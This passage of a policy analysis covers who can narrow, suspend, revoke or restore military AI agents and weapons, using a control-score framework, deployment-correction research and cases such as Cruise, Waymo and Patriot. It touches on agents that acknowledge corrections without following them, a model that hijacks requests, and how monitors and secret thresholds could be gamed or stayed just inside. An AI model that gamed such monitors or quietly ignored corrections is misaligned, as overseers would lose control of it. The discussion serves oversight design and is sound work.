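A monitor shows that the ammunition reserve has fallen, but the decision rule uses p, the probability that the agent is unsound. Suppose that 2% of agents like this one are unsound, and that over a month the alarm sounds for 60% of unsound agents and 3% of sound ones. Of 1,000 such agents, 12 of the 20 unsound ones and about 29 of the 980 sound ones set off the alarm. After an alarm, p is 12 out of 41, or about 29%, and the headquarters should narrow the agent's use.

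If the alarm also sounded for 20% of sound agents, it would raise p to only about 6%. That would still justify narrowing the agent's use, but a second alarm of the same kind should not count as further evidence if both have the same harmless cause.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for agents in military headquarters. Richard and colleagues say a primary unresolved issue is calibration, which means deciding what kind and amount of behavioural change should lead to new tests, a return to an earlier version or the end of a system's use. The cost calculation doesn't resolve this, because it gives a threshold for p but not how far the reserve must fall before p crosses it.

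Testers could obtain some of the missing numbers. They could plant known faults in copies of the agent's memory and count how many set off the alarm, then run sound copies to count the false alarms. But the first count would cover only faults that somebody had thought of, and estimating how many agents in use are unsound would also require records from many headquarters. Until then, an institution can set provisional thresholds from its estimate of the consequences of false alarms and missed faults, investigate a sample of agents that set off no alarm as well as those that did, and revise the thresholds as results accumulate.

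### A proposed control score

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, published in March, proposes a more automatic answer for military agents. The framework combines six measures into a Control Quality Score between 0 and 1:

- how closely the agent's reading of an order matches what the operator meant
- how far a correction changes the agent's behaviour
- how far the agent's beliefs differ from the operator's
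- how much remains of a budget for actions that are hard to reverse
- how recently the operator and the agent confirmed a shared picture of the situation
- what fraction of a group of agents still responds and behaves as ordered

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so high scores on five cannot offset a low score on the other. The agent works normally above 0.8, and operators check it more often between 0.6 and 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it may do little more than protect itself and hold its position, and below 0.2 it enters a safe state chosen beforehand.

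Parts of this would help with the resupply agent. If an officer tells it to restore ten truckloads of ammunition to its plans and it restores four, it scores 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for a moderate correction and 0.9 for a large one. Operators could therefore use the score to detect when the agent acknowledges instructions without properly following them. They would also issue small test corrections that the agent cannot tell from ordinary orders. When the score falls too low, software outside the agent would remove its access to tools, so it could not plan around the restriction.

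Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures still need to be calibrated against evidence. The evenly spaced cut-offs are not based on an estimate of the consequences of errors. A surveillance drone and an agent that supplies ammunition would face the same limits, although their errors could do very different amounts of harm. Using the lowest of the six measures also increases false alarms. If each measure wrongly gave a low reading 5% of the time, independently, at least one would do so 26% of the time.

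The rules also prevent an agent that has behaved perfectly from using most of the budget for irreversible actions that its commander gave it. Once the agent has used more than 40% of that budget, the budget measure falls below 0.6, and the overall score falls with it. The rules then freeze the budget and allow only reversible actions.

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which an opponent feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, then recovers to 0.71 after the commander resets one drone's beliefs, with the remaining budget now the lowest measure. Twelve minutes later the score is 0.86. A used budget does not refill by itself, so the score could not have risen unless the commander had granted more, and the scenario mentions no such grant. The example shows how the parts should fit together, but it is not evidence that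 the score would track control in a real operation.

An opponent could also exploit the score by feeding in data that lower one of the measures, which could force sound agents into restricted use at a critical moment. Sahoo calls this denial of governance and suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. Richard and colleagues also want to stop people from learning such limits, since anyone who knows a limit can stay just inside it.

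### Who may change a threshold

Whoever can change a threshold may in effect decide whether a system keeps operating. Sahoo divides this power among several institutions. The agency that buys the agent sets the required scores for interpreting orders and responding to corrections, while national regulators set minimum standards. The commander sets each mission's budget for irreversible actions and may replenish it.

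A commander can legitimately adjust that budget because missions differ, but a larger budget raises the score without improving anyone's control. If an agent has used 2.2 units of a budget of 5, its score on that measure is 0.56, and it may take only reversible actions. Doubling the budget raises the score to 0.78 and removes the restriction, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

Nuclear plants have less freedom. According to NRC training material, their limits come from the plant's safety analysis and become an attachment to the operating licence once the Commission approves them. Staff on shift cannot relax a limit just because a repair is taking too long. Plants in a special programme may calculate a longer repair time from the current risk, up to 30 days, but must recalculate it when the plant's condition changes.

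For the resupply agent, a sensible rule would let the commander tighten a threshold at once, but require the risk owner and a person outside the command to review the evidence and sign before anyone loosened one. Nobody could loosen a threshold to silence an alarm that was already sounding. The approval could include a small range for emergencies, with a firm upper limit like the plants' 30 days.

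The same rule should cover the baseline. If developers replace the frozen copy with the agent's latest version, the comparison no longer includes the drift accumulated since February, even though the 0.9-point threshold is unchanged. If the baseline updates automatically, this happens every day without anyone's signature.

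## Narrowing, suspending, revoking and restoring

When a trigger reopens an approval, somebody has to decide how much of the agent's work to stop. The choices range from removing its access to one database to ending the approval. They differ in who can carry them out, how quickly they take effect and what work the staff must take over.

### From removing a tool to ending the approval

The table lists the choices for the resupply agent, roughly from mildest to most severe. It assumes a tenth of the agent's 40 daily plans involve ammunition. The times are illustrative.

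| Action | Example | Who is able to do it | Time needed | What the headquarters loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | Cut access to the transport database | Database administrator | Minutes | Officers must assign the trucks themselves |
| Limit the task or place | Stop planning ammunition | Developer | Minutes if each task has its own switch, otherwise days | Staff draft four plans a day by hand |
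| Require more human sign-off | A second officer signs every ammunition plan | Commander | By the next shift | About 40 minutes of an officer's day |
| Return to an earlier version | Reload the memory saved two weeks ago | Developer, or the supplier if the fault is in the model | An hour if a tested copy is ready | What the agent has learned since, such as a bridge closure |
| Suspend | Halt all drafting | Administrator | Minutes | Help with all 40 plans until the agent returns |
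| Revoke | End the approval and close the agent's accounts | Approving official and administrator | Minutes to stop the agent, perhaps days to find every copy | Help with all 40 plans, unless somebody signs a new approval |

An administrator can cut the agent off in minutes but may not be allowed to, because that authority belongs to the approving official, who probably has no password. A headquarters that plans through the night therefore needs an administrator on call who knows whose orders to follow.

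Which restrictions are more severe also depends on the details. Losing access to the transport database makes the agent less convenient, but losing access to the stock database stops it from planning at all. If a second officer had to read all 40 plans at ten minutes each, the extra sign-off would take nearly seven hours a day.

The action has to match the cause of the problem. Restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory removes bad behavior that the agent learned last week, but it does not fix a fault that was in the supplier's model from the start.

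### Deployment corrections

In 2023 most public work on the risks of advanced AI models dealt with testing before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave the first full treatment of what a developer could do when a model proved dangerous afterwards. They grouped the possible corrections into five kinds:

- restricting who may use the model
- limiting how often people may use it
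- removing capabilities or features, for example by filtering its outputs or reducing its independence
- restricting what people may use it for, including which tools it may operate
- shutting it down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it

A developer can combine these measures. In one invented scenario, people use a model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The developer cuts the number of requests customers may make each hour, but exempts a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In another scenario, the developer rejects a similar exemption because attackers could break into the exempt accounts.

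O'Brien and colleagues let each developer decide who should have the power to act, but wanted that decision written down before an incident. Some corrections have to be automatic, since a filter must block a dangerous answer before the user reads it. People also need to be able to act when no preset threshold has been crossed. In a third scenario, a model hijacks other customers' requests overnight, and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep.

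All of this requires the developer to control access to the model. Once customers have downloaded a model to their own computers, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), placed the corrections in a broader risk management system, supported by thresholds, logging and continuous monitoring. Later work has addressed how a correction spreads through an agent with memory and subagents, and what evidence is needed before a system regains a permission, both of which the 2023 framework treated only briefly.

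### Why a revocation takes time to work

Suppose the headquarters has approval to add a subagent that books trucks, and a second headquarters now runs a copy of the resupply agent that shares its memory. At noon the approving official revokes the main agent's approval because it has been using a false travel time for a mountain road. An administrator shuts down the main agent within minutes. The subagent keeps booking trucks for the morning's plans, and the copy keeps drafting until somebody at the second headquarters stops it. The false travel time remains in the shared memory, along with any summaries that repeat it. Officers have already released plans based on it, and soldiers are loading the trucks.

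Richard and colleagues claim that revocation, like correction, must reach all the stored information that affects decisions "within mission timelines". This requires a way to tell which information is still valid, because an agent's memory can hold both an old fact and its replacement with no indication of which is current. Developers also need a way to return the agent to a known baseline without discarding everything it has learned.

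Researchers have proposed partial solutions in which software traces an agent's actions to the records that authorised them and can reverse a limited set of decisions, but the reversal discards dependencies built up since the last saved state. Software can also record the links between a fact and the summaries, copies and actions that rely on it, then repair them all after a correction. According to Richard and colleagues, current designs often fail to keep corrections consistent once information has spread across subagents and sessions, and harm accumulates until every copy has acknowledged the change.

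The resupply agent shows what a mission timeline could mean in practice. Suppose officers release its 40 plans evenly over 24 hours, each convoy leaves 12 hours after its plan is released, and the journey takes a day. At noon, 20 convoys are waiting to leave and 40 are on the road. Another leaves every 36 minutes. If the depots hear of the revocation four hours late, six or seven more convoys will leave on plans that nobody has rechecked. But if an officer starts checking at once, spends ten minutes on each plan and begins with the next convoy to leave, the checks will stay ahead of the departures.

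Revocation must therefore take effect before the next step that staff cannot easily undo. A revocation that takes four hours is fast enough for a convoy that leaves tonight but too slow for one that leaves at one o'clock. Turning back every convoy already on the road could leave units without fuel, so the order to revoke should state which plans to stop, which to recheck and which to carry out.

Permissions that expire quickly would help with forgotten copies. If every copy and subagent had to renew its permission each hour from a central server, none could work for more than an hour after a revocation. However, a broken network link would also stop agents that were working properly, and the headquarters would still have to deal with the plans it had already released.

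### Restoring what was taken away

Giving ammunition planning back to an agent after a repair takes more evidence than taking it away, which a single bad plan can justify. One good plan after the repair is almost no reason to restore the use. Suppose the repair failed and the agent still gets 5% of its ammunition plans wrong. At four plans a day, it has an 81% chance of getting through a day without an error, but its chance of drafting 60 correct plans in a row is below 5%. Those 60 plans would take 15 days at the normal rate, during which the agent could draft plans for comparison while officers used their own. Testers could get the same number of results sooner with prepared problems.

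Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes a similar argument about weapons in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. His example is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area while it looks for a target. Jamming cuts the drone's data link and degrades its navigation, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns. If the software restores permission as soon as one reading improves, a few seconds of improvement may be enough to let the weapon attack. An opponent could exploit this by switching a jammer on and off, which can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

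Readings that hover around a threshold could also make the weapon gain and lose permission repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Engineers use two thresholds to keep a heating system from constantly switching on and off in the same way. The heating might come on at 19 degrees and stay on until the room reaches 21.

Oktenli's rule is to narrow a weapon's permissions immediately and restore them deliberately. Designers would first state what evidence the weapon needs for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking. If a mandatory condition failed, the weapon would lose permission for that action. Regaining it would require sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. The restored permission would be tied to that evidence, so it would not carry over if the target track or the model version changed.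 Testers would then try to trick the weapon into regaining permission too early. Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for all weapons, since a defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians.

An opponent who knows the rule could jam continuously to keep the weapon from attacking. Oktenli replies that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It could still navigate, follow a target or relay data, and it might still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed. This reduces the opponent's gain, but an opponent who only wants to prevent an attack may still succeed for as long as the jamming lasts. The rule therefore makes most sense where a wrongful attack would be much worse than a missed one. Oktenli argues from how such systems work and offers no test results, so the right waiting times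 remain an open question.

Narrowing a system's use quickly and widening it slowly makes sense even without an opponent. Even if the same cost threshold governs both decisions, a system that has just failed is more likely to be unsound, so it takes more evidence to bring the doubt back below the threshold. Each change also disrupts the staff, who have to take over work when use is narrowed and hand it back when use is widened.

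Vaccine trials already work this way. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a company or an independent safety board could pause a COVID-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill. Before the trial could restart, the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the process can be cumbersome. The delay also does harm if the product turns out to be sound. A headquarters can limit that harm by setting a date for the decision on restoration and returning the work in stages, starting with ammunition for units that hold large reserves.

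O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing, ideally with outside experts, before developers restore an AI model, and an extremely high bar for restoring any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. Developers may face commercial pressure to restore a model too soon if their contracts promise customers a minimum level of availability, so O'Brien and colleagues advise them to include an exception for serious incidents.

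### Cruise and Waymo in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, has restricted two taxi companies in different ways.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by an unknown person struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop, and did not disclose that the taxi had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV,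 2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company's safety committee suspended freeway driving in Phoenix alone, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* On 18 May, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways the next day, as AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) reports. The Phoenix suspension had not worked because the problem also existed elsewhere.

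Waymo updated its software and announced on 30 July that it was returning to freeways, starting in Phoenix (SFist, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states as well (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the evidence the department wants before it will consider lifting the ban.

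| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the order | 22 days after the crash, 11 after the department received the full video | 5 days after the second November incident |
| Scope removed | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on California freeways |
| Scope kept | Testing with a safety driver | City streets |
| Company's response | Paused its driverless cars in San Francisco | Paused freeway rides in all its markets and continued freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel |
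| Terms of return | Show that it has corrected the deficiencies | Show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations |
| Date of return | None set | None set |

The department could remove freeways from Waymo's scope because its main concern was cars entering freeway construction zones. City streets also have roadworks and police vehicles, so some of the risk remained, but city traffic is slower. Cruise's fault was harder to isolate, since a car can hit a pedestrian on almost any street. The car in the crash was operating under the other permit, but the department suspended driverless testing as well because test cars might behave the same way. Cruise's silence about the second movement also made a partial restriction harder to justify, because the department would have had to rely on Cruise's reports about any cars left in service.

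The two returns to freeways also differ in who judges the evidence. Waymo paused voluntarily in May and announced its own return in July, but this time it must satisfy the DMV. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* had already criticised the company's repairs after its June recall. But a longer wait might not have exposed the remaining problem, because the November incidents came 14 weeks after Waymo announced its return. Evidence for a return must include tests of the condition that caused the withdrawal, in this case many kinds of freeway closure.

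California adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists targeted restrictions among the enforcement tools the rules authorise. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can reduce a company's fleet, restrict the hours, areas, road types and weather in which it operates, or require a person in the car. The department normally gives 30 days' notice but can act immediately against an imminent hazard. The company may then request a hearing within five days, which the department must provide within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

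To regain the lost scope, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The department decides how much evidence is enough, but the rules for expansion are more specific. A company that wants to add a new type of road must file an amended application and, for ordinary cars, complete at least 25,000 test miles. The department can also lift a revocation once the company has corrected the problem, which makes revoking a permit less distinct from suspending it.

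The rules also let local emergency officials narrow use much faster, by sending a company an electronic message that closes an area, for example around a fire. The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The closure ends after a period that the officials set and can extend. Automatic restoration is reasonable here because the restriction is due to a condition outside the car, and the officials at the scene can tell when that condition has passed.

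### Working without the system

California could bar Waymo from freeways without stranding its passengers, who could still take a slower route or another taxi. Waymo has more to lose than they do. Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), expects the main effect to be on airport trips, which he considers a large part of the business's potential value.

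A headquarters may have no such alternative. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people depend on a model more as more of them adopt it and use it for more sensitive work, and that this makes developers less willing to restrict it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither company had many customers who had built their work around the model.

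Suppose a planner needs two hours to draft a resupply plan by hand, and a headquarters needs 40 plans a day. That would keep ten planners busy for eight hours each. If the headquarters moves six of them to other work once the agent arrives, the remaining four can draft only 16 plans a day. Revoking the agent's approval would then leave 24 plans undrafted every day. The official would have the same legal power to revoke as on the first day, but using it would do far more harm, so the official would reasonably want stronger evidence first.

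O'Brien and colleagues advise developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an earlier model, conventional software or human operators. They add that for some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback. An earlier model helps only if the supplier still makes it available and it does not have the same fault.

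For the resupply agent, the staff could plan by hand for one day each month while somebody counts their finished plans and errors. If they can finish only 16 plans, the commander can decide beforehand which units and supplies come first. If 16 plans would not cover the essential fuel and water, then while the agent is still working well, the headquarters should bring back some planners or reduce what it asks of the agent.

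## Who can stop a fielded military system

A headquarters that has kept its planners in practice can manage without the resupply agent, but somebody still needs the authority to stop it. The US Air Force has had to decide who has that authority over aircraft, because engineers sometimes find a serious fault in a fleet that is already flying.

### A new fault in aircraft already flying

Pentagon policy requires an official to accept a known risk before people are exposed to it. But when engineers find a new fault in a fielded aircraft, crews are already exposed to the risk. Forbes explains that under the policy, the military had to either get a signature immediately or ground the whole fleet until an official signed. High risks caused the most trouble because both an acquisition executive and the user representative must agree to accept them.

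In September 2015 the Air Force published a procedure for this situation:

1. A programme manager who identifies a High risk that nobody has accepted must notify two people within 24 hours. One is the acquisition executive. The other is the commander of the lead command for that aircraft, who acts as user representative.
2. The notice automatically creates an interim acceptance of the risk, unless one of the two objects. The programme manager sets its length, typically several days, and uses the time to warn units, look for changes in procedure that would help, and describe the risk more fully.
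3. Before the interim period ends, the programme manager asks for a longer acceptance. This gives engineers time to work out whether a change to the aircraft could lower the risk, what it would cost and how long it would take.
4. The programme manager then reports back and may ask for an extension. If nothing more can reduce the risk, the extension can cover the rest of the aircraft's life.

If a fault may destroy an aircraft before anyone can fix it, the programme manager can use the first notice to recommend temporarily grounding the fleet. The acquisition executive then has 24 hours to tell the commander of every command that flies the aircraft whether the executive supports the recommendation.

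| Acquisition executive | User representative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to accept the risk | Agrees | Flying may continue |
| Willing to accept the risk | Refuses | Each commander grounds their own aircraft or accepts the risk |
| Supports grounding | Has nothing to agree to | Each commander grounds their own aircraft or accepts the risk |

Only an operational commander can ground aircraft, and only those under that command. The programme manager and the acquisition executive can only recommend grounding. The user representative can block the acquisition executive's acceptance, but that doesn't ground any aircraft. The decision whether to ground them then passes to several commanders, who may decide differently about the same fault.

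If nobody responds to the first notice, the aircraft keep flying. That default is reasonable for a few days, since grounding a fleet over every new High rating would also do harm. But the programme manager, who is also responsible for the schedule, decides how long that period lasts. The right to object is the main protection, and it works only if the two recipients read the notice promptly.

These rules date from 2015. The department has since moved the underlying policy into its 2020 instruction, and the Air Force has changed some of the officials' titles. The 24-hour deadlines and the automatic acceptance may no longer apply, so a programme would need to confirm them before relying on them.

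An earlier document, the U.S. Air Force's *Risk Identification and Acceptance for Airworthiness Determinations* (2011), gave engineers more power. It required the technical airworthiness authority to revoke an aircraft's flight release if the responsible official declined to accept the aircraft's risks. Forbes's account of the 2015 procedure does not mention flight releases, so it is unclear whether a commander could have kept flying an aircraft after engineers revoked its release.

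### What a commander knows and lacks

Commanders have a good claim to the power to stop a fielded system because they answer for both the mission and the crews. One commander's crews may be flying training sorties that can wait a month, while another's are evacuating wounded soldiers. An order from the capital to ground every aircraft would treat the two alike. Unlike an acquisition executive, commanders can also enforce their decision at once, because the pilots already take orders from them.

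A commander usually lacks evidence from the rest of the fleet. Suppose a fault destroys an average of one aircraft per 100,000 flight hours, which was just enough for a High rating in the Air Force's 2011 risk table. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would lose an average of 0.6 aircraft a year, and a commander with 50 of them would lose 0.15. If losses are independent, that commander has an 86% chance of seeing no loss in a year and could then honestly report that the aircraft seem fine, even though the fleet as a whole has a 45% chance of at least one loss.

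Engineers' predictions cannot fully replace this evidence. The 2011 bulletin warned that the Air Force could expect to lose mature aircraft at about ten times the predicted rate, and new aircraft at an even higher rate. It also required programme managers to express each risk as expected losses and deaths over time, and to keep the airworthiness authority informed of mishaps and new risks. A commander deciding whether to ground aircraft needs the same figures.

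It isn't certain that anyone will collect monitoring data on an AI system after it is deployed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Some projects were at an early stage and may not have had monitoring plans yet. But the Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

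Pooled records matter just as much for the resupply agent. Suppose three headquarters each use a copy, and the agent omits the ammunition reserve from one plan in 2,000. Each headquarters would see the error about once every 50 days, and an officer who corrected it might never mention it. Pooled records would include a new case about every 17 days, so someone reading them could recognise a pattern much sooner.

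The Air Force's timeline would also be too slow, because during a five-day interim acceptance the three copies would draft 600 plans, as many as testers examined before fielding.

### Britain's out-of-use rule

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, sets the opposite default. If an operational system behaves outside its acceptable bounds, it must be removed from use until somebody reviews it "at the appropriate level". Under a wider rule, both development and use must stop safely when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or there is a catastrophic risk. They may resume only when people can manage the risk sufficiently.

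In the terms used for the resupply agent, this is a duty to suspend. It doesn't depend on anyone's rank or on a commander's view of the mission. But the rule doesn't identify who must carry it out, even though the directive elsewhere defines "must" as a compulsory requirement on "the actioner".

The directive as a whole binds all the ministry's staff, and it specifically lists project teams, policy makers and end users, including operators and maintainers. Read literally, the duty therefore falls equally on the logistics officer who notices the bad drafts, the commander, the project team and the official who approved the agent. Because they all share the duty, the first person who sees a problem can act without waiting for permission, but each of them can also assume that someone else is dealing with it. The logistics officer may have no means of switching the agent off for the whole headquarters,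 and the project team may not hear about the drafts for a week.

Other parts of the directive could close the gap. Those who govern a system must identify who is responsible for it at each level, and someone must specify who is ultimately accountable for its use in each agreed setting. Each organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must also create suitable roles with clearly defined responsibilities. The officer could require every approval to name the person who takes the system out of use and a deputy to cover nights and leave.

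Somebody also has to define the acceptable bounds. The directive requires projects to set performance targets and to constrain a system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function. For the resupply agent, the bounds might be one theatre, 40 plans a day and an ammunition reserve within 0.9 points of the frozen copy's. Without figures like these, the agent could go on drafting plans for days while the logistics officer and the programme manager argued about whether it had left its bounds.

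It is also unclear who should conduct the review. Under the directive, the most serious ethical risks go to a top civil servant or to ministers for approval, so it would make sense for a system with those risks to return to the same level for review. However, the out-of-use rule does not require this. The ministry must review the directive at least every two years, and the current public text dates from November 2024, so a revision could soon settle both points.

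### Autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons is much more precise about who approves a system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most such weapons need two senior approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to the first. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

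A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or an opponent's expected countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved version that the original approval no longer covers it. These triggers are sensible, and they include changes outside the weapon itself. Because the military services submit weapons for review, they are the first to judge whether a difference is substantial, although they can ask a working group for advice.

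The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. The department's ethical principles require the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

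These measures end an attack or switch off a weapon, but the approval stays in force and other units can go on using the same design. After fielding, the responsible service must monitor for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing, and commanders must keep the weapon's use within what the reviewers approved. The directive does not name anyone to suspend or revoke the approval. Its flow chart bars fielding a weapon that fails the review, but has no path for withdrawing one that passed. The three reviewers could presumably withdraw their approval, and the secretary could certainly order it withdrawn, but the directive sets no trigger, procedure or deadline for doing so. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, and the directive does not require the waiver to expire.

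These rules do not cover the resupply agent because it is not a weapon. They also exclude unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that it is unclear where the directive would place agents that propose courses of action to commanders. An agent might choose which targets an officer sees first without being part of a weapon.

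Just Security also describes weapons that could operate autonomously but that forces use with more human control. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, operators of the company's Altius drones make the final decision to attack, although the drones can carry out the whole mission themselves. Directive 3000.09 forbids commanders from lifting such a restriction without the proper approval. But if the restriction exists only in operating procedures, an order can remove it in practice, and the weapon will work just as well afterwards.

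### The rewrite and the 2027 defence bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, required the Pentagon to update the 2023 Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year after that. By early December there had been no public report of a new version, so the 2023 directive remained the latest known text.

The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command and fits a policy of adopting AI faster. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but doesn't specify who should take that action. It also orders a separate policy, also due within 90 days, on the use of AI in national security systems generally. That policy need not be limited to weapons, so it may matter more for the resupply agent.

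*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April. The guidance envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But people who can only watch a system offer little protection, so the shift makes it more important to settle who can halt it.

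Congress may change who can stop a fielded military system. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved provisions on the subject. According to the National Law Review, Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget, career fields and authority over operational testing. In October, only the Senate's version of the bill contained the section.

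The Pentagon is going ahead with a similar plan, Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Officials were to discuss the command's proposed acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. Under the memo, the secretary would delegate whatever powers are already available if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The president can create the command under existing law, but the National Law Review notes that the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander and that the broader budget and acquisition powers may need new legislation.

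Such a command could give one officer both the fleet-wide evidence that Air Force commanders lack and the authority to act on it. But its mission is to field uncrewed systems quickly, and its commander would have to withdraw systems that the command had tested and promoted. The published descriptions of section 917 and the November memo do not identify anyone else who could withdraw them.

### Patriot in 2003

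A restriction can leave the dangerous part of a system in place, as happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with Patriot, an air defence missile system that can fire automatically while its operators supervise. On 23 March, a US Army Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait for a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members.

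According to later published accounts, Patriot units then kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. The radar still tracked targets, but the launchers could not fire until someone made them ready. The forces using Patriot, not the officials who had bought it, narrowed its use in this way. On 2 April, ten days after the first deaths, operators saw a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and a battery still in automatic mode fired, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

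The precaution could work only if the order to make the launchers ready was not also permission to fire, but in automatic mode it was. Switching off automatic fire would have kept the two decisions separate, but a crew facing a real ballistic missile has very little time to approve an interception.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published its findings in January 2005, 22 months after the Tornado's loss. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control. The board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties with about 60 Patriot units in the region, so the batteries had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate could produce several deaths, and no peacetime test would have included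 that many encounters.

A Patriot battery defending a base would probably not need the senior reviews under today's Directive 3000.09. The directive exempts supervised weapons that protect occupied sites from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they engage objects such as missiles and aircraft and do not select people as targets. The exemption allows for how fast these defences have to act, but it also means the senior officials would not have examined the kind of system that killed the three airmen.

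### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks for the US Army, is deciding how much AI agents may do alone. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten, to train agents for the same jobs as its human staff, such as data engineer and network analyst. The agents first worked in an isolated test environment. Each agent must pass a job qualification before its first mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that 17 groups of agents were scanning the Pentagon's network every day. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the command had mapped out a complete cyber protection team of agents.

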